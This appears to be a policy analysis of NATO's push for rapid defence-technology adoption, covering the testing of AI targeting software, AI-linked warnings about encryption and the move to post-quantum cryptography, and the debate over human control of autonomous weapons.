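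Most of this helps governments to find and test products. The promises that would put equipment into soldiers' hands remain largely unfulfilled, including the $40 billion, more flexible procurement rules and a larger share of new technology in Allied forces. The Scale-Up Package does not state how many products Allies have adopted within 24 months. The 24-month target cannot be fully tested before June 2027, when needs that governments identified on the day leaders endorsed the plan would fall due. In UK Defence Journal, a NATO official called the target achievable. Rutte seemed less satisfied on 29 October 2026, when he urged national arms procurement officials to turn commitments into contracts, according to NATO (2026).

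### Software that recommends targets

The main objection to applying Rutte's "good enough" rule to AI is that the rule is much harder to defend for software that tells an officer what to attack than for a cheap drone. Goussac and Boulanin, whose research the Dutch and Canadian defence ministries funded, explain why such software takes time to test. Engineers can test a missile or a vehicle repeatedly under the same conditions and expect the same result. Software based on machine learning, which picks up patterns from data, is harder to verify. Testers have to rely on simulations and field trials, which give only "a partial picture" of how it might fail, and when it does fail, they often cannot tell why.

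Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions adds another step by requiring states that are party to it to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The treaty does not define "new", which causes little trouble with a tank that stays the same for years. But if a supplier changes its software every two weeks, lawyers have to decide which of up to 26 versions a year need a fresh review.

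Even in Ukraine, products that Brave1 funds or sells reportedly go through a legal and ethical review, though few details are public. But the government does not intend to regulate AI in defence, because it fears slowing innovation. In the United States, the Pentagon's Replicator initiative aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months while keeping existing rules on testing and senior approval. Goussac and Boulanin find it unclear how the Pentagon can apply those rules on such a short schedule.

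They want governments to write requirements for responsible use into the specification and the contract, since adding them later is difficult. Governments should also ask whether the task needs AI, stay able to check suppliers' claims independently, and make clear who is responsible for each decision. Buying in small steps can help with this if someone is responsible for each step. They do not conclude that armies must go slowly, but they see a danger in treating speed as the only purpose of reform.

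NATO's nearest thing to a reply is in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan, which Allies had endorsed eight months earlier. The risks Allies accept in it are "acquisition and procedural risks", such as backing a product that fails its trials. They also promise to follow international law and the Principles of Responsible Use. Half of the 24 months is for testing and integration, and the Innovation Badges could give buyers some evidence beyond the supplier's claims. These provisions answer the charge that NATO wants speed whatever the consequences, but do not show that 12 months is enough to test and integrate targeting software. The plan sets no separate schedule for such software, though the footnote lets the time vary.

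Whether a six is good enough depends largely on how much harm a failure does and whether anyone notices it. When one of Jajcay's drones failed, the army lost $500 and the operator knew at once. A targeting program can fail by recommending a building with no soldiers in it, and the mistake may look exactly like a correct answer. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations and 60% are right. Officers who catch nine out of ten errors would still miss 40. If 95% were right, they would miss five, provided they checked just as carefully, which is hard when the program is nearly always right.

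Whether to field a system early also depends on what its score measures. Britain's policy is to deliver a "minimum deployable capability" quickly and then improve it. A program that reliably recognises only one type of rocket launcher might score six for usefulness and nine for reliability. An army could field it early and add other targets as each passed testing. A program that covers every type of target but is wrong four times in ten should stay in the laboratory. Software that predicts when trucks need repair could go into service with both limited coverage and frequent errors, since a mistake usually wastes only a spare part or a mechanic's afternoon.

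Counter-drone systems, on which Allies plan to spend $40 billion, are a harder case. A system that misses four drones in ten is far better than nothing over a Ukrainian trench. That miss rate might also be tolerable near a civilian airport in Poland, but it would not be tolerable there for the system to sometimes mistake a passenger aircraft for a drone.

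## AI as a threat to encryption, and human control of weapons

Rutte was optimistic about AI's effect on democracy before he spoke publicly of it as a threat to NATO's encryption. At the end of the Davos session in January 2025, the moderator asked him for a final thought on how to save Western democracy. According to NATO's transcript, he answered that AI was "on balance" very good news for democracy in the West because it opens up "a huge fund of wisdom and information". As evidence, he said that many of his friends had replaced Google with AI tools for search.

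He spent the rest of his answer on party politics. He said voters were leaving the centrist parties because those parties had no answer on migration or on how to tackle climate change and keep economies competitive. "This has nothing to do with AI," he added.

The words "on balance" imply that AI also has costs for democracy, but Rutte named none. NATO's 2024 AI strategy, by contrast, warns that hostile information campaigns using AI could affect elections and weaken trust in institutions. Rutte may be right about why voters are unhappy, but a voter angry about migration is also a good target for invented stories about migrants. He gave a quick answer at the end of a panel, so it is weak evidence of a considered view.

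### What Rutte told reporters in December 2026

On 7 December 2026, Rutte told reporters in Brussels that people used to think encryption would be at risk only once quantum technology was fully in operation, but were now warning that it could happen sooner. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he said NATO had already taken the danger extremely seriously, and that the latest American warning was another reason to stay a step ahead. According to Henriques, Rutte called AI crucial and said the need to stay ahead applied to NATO's military commanders and all its work on innovation.

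Rutte was passing on other people's assessment. In these accounts he does not claim that anyone has broken NATO's encryption or say when someone might. The subject matters because NATO uses encrypted networks to run operations and share intelligence. An enemy who could read those messages would know NATO's plans, and one who could forge them might send false orders.

### What the AI companies disclosed

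Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the US government's most sensitive networks, and two other US bodies issued a joint warning on 2 December. AI companies had told them of discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". The three bodies added that these did not pose "an immediate and widespread threat".

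The NSA separately urged owners, operators and suppliers of the most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It also told operators to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some that many websites use. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, then backed the call in a joint statement. According to Henriques, they want the switch made as quickly as possible to protect critical infrastructure, online banking, private messages and software updates.

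The NSA's warning gave no details of the discoveries, according to Anadolu Ajansı. Withholding them avoids telling attackers how to exploit the discoveries, but it also leaves people who run affected systems unsure how exposed they are. Rutte's caution therefore seems right. US officials say the discoveries affect encryption now in use, but have not said that they endanger any particular NATO system.

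### Why post-quantum encryption is the remedy

Most secure communication begins with two computers agreeing on a secret key over a line that others may be listening to. The common methods rely on a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse, which in RSA is multiplication. Anyone can work out that 53 × 61 = 3,233, but finding the two factors from 3,233 takes longer, and when the product has more than 600 digits, no known method on an ordinary computer can find them in a useful time. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could, which is why people expected the threat to encryption to come from quantum technology.

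But nobody has proved that factoring, or the problems behind other common encryption systems, are hard for ordinary computers. They seem hard because mathematicians have tried for decades without finding a fast method. If an AI model finds one, an attacker won't need a quantum computer, and the risk Rutte described could come early. Onalert reports that some scientists were already worried about encryption because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had solved major mathematical problems in recent months.

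Post-quantum encryption replaces factoring with different problems. The main US standard for agreeing on keys uses a version of this one:

b = As + e (mod q)

Here A is a public table of numbers, s is a secret list of numbers and e is a list of small random errors. "Mod q" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by q. An attacker sees A and b and wants to find s. Without the errors, the attacker could do this by elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations. But each step of elimination combines and enlarges the errors until they hide the answer. Neither Shor's method nor any other published method helps the attacker.

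This security is also unproved. In 2022 two researchers, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, broke SIKE, a candidate for a post-quantum standard, in about an hour on an ordinary computer. SIKE used different mathematics from the standards the US government chose, but experts had studied it for years without breaking it. An AI system that can find weaknesses in the old methods may one day find some in the new ones. Switching now is still sensible, because there are known threats to the old methods and so far none to the new ones.

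Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, judges readiness more by agility than by confidence in any single algorithm. An agile system lets its owner replace the encryption method without rebuilding the rest of the system. This may matter more to NATO than the choice of algorithm, because a radio or satellite can stay in service for decades.

### Why the switch cannot wait

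An attacker can record encrypted messages today and read them after a breakthrough in codebreaking. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose, according to *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026). Switching to new encryption does not protect messages that an adversary has already stored.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple test for whether an organisation is already late:

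years the secrets must last + years the switch will take > years until someone breaks the old encryption

Suppose a military plan must stay secret for 10 years, the switch to new encryption takes five, and the old encryption fails in eight. A plan sent today becomes readable two years too soon, and one sent just before the switch is complete becomes readable seven years too soon. Rutte warns that the old encryption may fail sooner than NATO thought. Allies can't control when that happens and have little control over how long a war plan must stay secret, so their only real option is to switch faster.

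The quantum roadmap NATO approved in July 2026 gives no date for completing post-quantum encryption, according to 新京报's *北约秘书长吕特警告：AI或早于预期攻破北约加密系统* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report based partly on the state news agency Xinhua. The report also says that one slow Ally could be the weak link in a shared network. The concern is fair, but how much an enemy could read would depend on what that Ally receives. Rutte can press slow governments to replace their radios, but he cannot do it for them.

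The Rapid Adoption Action Plan's 24-month limit would be generous here. A government that identified the need on the day Rutte spoke would have until December 2028, although the NSA wants its own operators to speed up immediately. An army will still be slower than a software company, which mostly has to update programs, because the army may have to open up aircraft and certify new hardware. Rushing is also risky, because a programmer who installs a strong algorithm incorrectly can leak the key, which lets an attacker in without breaking the algorithm.

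### What keeping humans in control could mean

In the same remarks, Rutte said there is always a principle of human involvement to ensure that control is kept. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish version says the human takes part in the process, Onalert's Greek version says the human is at the centre, and Henriques's Portuguese version says the human is kept in the whole "circuito" (circuit). All three could be translations of "human in the loop", a common English phrase in debates about military AI, but that is a guess.

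It matters because specialists often use "in the loop" for something quite specific. Applied to a drone that can recognise tanks, Rutte's principle could mean any of the following:

- An officer approves each strike. The drone finds a tank, sends a picture and waits for permission.
- An officer supervises. The drone attacks tanks in a given area by itself, but the officer watches and can call it off. Specialists call this "on the loop".
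- A commander is answerable afterwards. The drone may have no contact with anyone once launched, but the person who sent it has to account for what it destroyed.

If an enemy jams the radio link, the first becomes impossible and the second loses its safeguard. Only the third still works, but it comes too late to help anyone the drone has killed by mistake.

NATO's Principles of Responsible Use call for an off switch and a responsible human being, but not for human approval of each attack. Its Autonomy Implementation Plan of October 2022 applies the same principles to autonomous systems. Similarly, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise when deciding to launch a weapon.

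So if Rutte meant that a person always approves each strike, he went beyond NATO's policy and was wrong about weapons that Allies already own. The Phalanx gun, which many NATO warships carry, can detect, track and shoot at an incoming missile automatically, since the crew may have only seconds to react. More likely, he was reassuring reporters that people remain in charge overall, because he had been talking about encryption and AI across NATO's work rather than weapons in particular. That principle is sound, but it doesn't settle nearly any of the questions that governments disagree about.

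### The dispute over autonomous weapons

British officials have considered ending the rule that humans always choose targets, on the grounds that adversaries will not follow it. The military case for this is strong. Jamming often caused Jajcay's drones to fail, and a drone that can choose its own target does not need the link that the enemy is jamming. If only one side requires human approval of targets, its drones will fail more often and its soldiers will be at greater risk.

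That argument shows the rule's disadvantages, but not what should replace it. Countries must obey the law of armed conflict even when their enemy breaks it, so Russian conduct could not excuse Britain for using a drone that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. But the law does not expressly require a person to choose every target, so Britain could lawfully give up the rule if it had good evidence that its drones make that distinction well enough. Gathering that evidence is hard, for the reasons Goussac and Boulanin give about testing.

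Human Rights Watch and PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, want a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as any weapon that selects and attacks targets without meaningful human control. The treaty would regulate other autonomous weapons. It would prohibit a drone that hunted individual soldiers, but might allow one that attacked only radar stations if its operator limited where and for how long it could search.

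Better software would make fewer mistakes, but it would not resolve two of their objections. They argue that a machine cannot understand the value of a human life, and that no one should be killed because software matched a pattern. They also see a gap in responsibility. A court might find no one guilty of a mistaken killing, because the commander may not have been able to foresee it and the programmer never chose the target.

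In September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control" of weapons. The phrase has wide appeal partly because it is vague. Most supporters take it to mean that a person understands how the weapon behaves, knows the situation well enough to judge an attack, and can limit or stop it. American officials have preferred "judgment" to "control" because a commander can exercise judgment before launch even if they can't influence the weapon afterwards.

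A treaty would be hard to enforce because a software update could allow a drone that needs an operator's approval to choose its own targets, and inspectors could not detect that change by counting drones as they count missiles. Russia has opposed a binding treaty, and if it stayed out, the countries that joined would have the disadvantage that worries British officials.

Supporters of a ban can point to the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most countries did, and many destroyed their stocks. Yet in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all Allies bordering Russia, moved to leave the treaty because they wanted mines for defence. A ban can change how most countries behave for a generation and still fail among those facing the greatest threat. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to ban than mines because they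 are more useful against a modern army.

There is more agreement on nuclear weapons. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor as Dutch prime minister, called in September 2025 for humans to keep control of them. The three Allies that have such weapons, the United States, Britain and France, had already committed in 2022 to human involvement in every action critical to a decision to use them. This commitment does little to weaken them militarily, because all three have submarines that are very hard to find and could strike back after an attack. Their leaders therefore have more time to decide than an interceptor crew does, and don't have to hand the decision to a machine for fear of losing the weapons first.

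### Whether staying ahead and keeping control conflict

Rutte mentioned staying ahead alongside keeping human control, as if they were parts of the same policy, and for encryption they are. A supervisor can call off a drone only if the drone receives the order and can check that it is genuine. An enemy who can forge that order could take control from both the supervisor and the drone, so better encryption makes human control more secure.

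A lead in sensor technology can also give crews more time to think. A cruise missile flying at 250 metres a second covers 50 kilometres in 200 seconds. A radar that detects it at 100 kilometres instead of 50 gives the crew 400 seconds, enough to check whether the object might be an airliner.

The two aims come into conflict when the advantage lies in acting quickly. Research published by the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, expects military AI to increase speed, autonomy, scale and uncertainty. How much of a problem this is for human review depends on whether the difficulty is too many decisions or too little time for each. Too many decisions can be solved with more people:

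reviewers needed = number of targets × time to review one ÷ time available

If 200 drones arrive over 10 minutes and an officer needs 30 seconds to check each one, 10 officers can check them all, though that is expensive. But if a missile appears 15 seconds from a ship, adding officers doesn't help, because none of them can finish a 30-second check in time.

Shortening the human check to five seconds would keep a person in the loop only in name. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers had about a minute to decide. A later Pentagon review found that Patriot operators had learned to trust the software, which was usually right. Human approval gave little protection because the operators had no independent way to check the system's output.

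Allies can automate their defences against incoming attacks without automating every other decision in a war. Participants in an Atlantic Council workshop considered a hypothetical attack on the Baltic region by a mass of AI-enabled drones, and ranked possible responses by how likely they were to escalate the conflict. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by conventional strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. A gun may have to fire at an incoming drone within seconds, but Allied governments can take hours to decide whether to bomb the base it came from. Letting software make that decision too would give up human control for no military gain.

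The hardest cases are offensive weapons that work by leaving the enemy no time to react. If NATO fields a faster weapon of this kind, Russia has a reason to automate its defences, which gives NATO a reason to automate further, much as in the security dilemma. Each step could give one side a brief lead while leaving both with less time for review. Being ahead does not solve this, because the leader's speed reduces the time the other side has.

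People can still decide in advance where such a weapon may operate, for how long and against what. A drone that may attack only armoured vehicles, in a 10-kilometre square, for the next 20 minutes is under much tighter control than one that may attack anything military until its battery runs out. But the officer who sets those limits has to predict what will enter the square. The longer the drone searches, the more likely it is that a bus full of refugees will arrive after someone last checked the area, and NATO's principles set no maximum search time.
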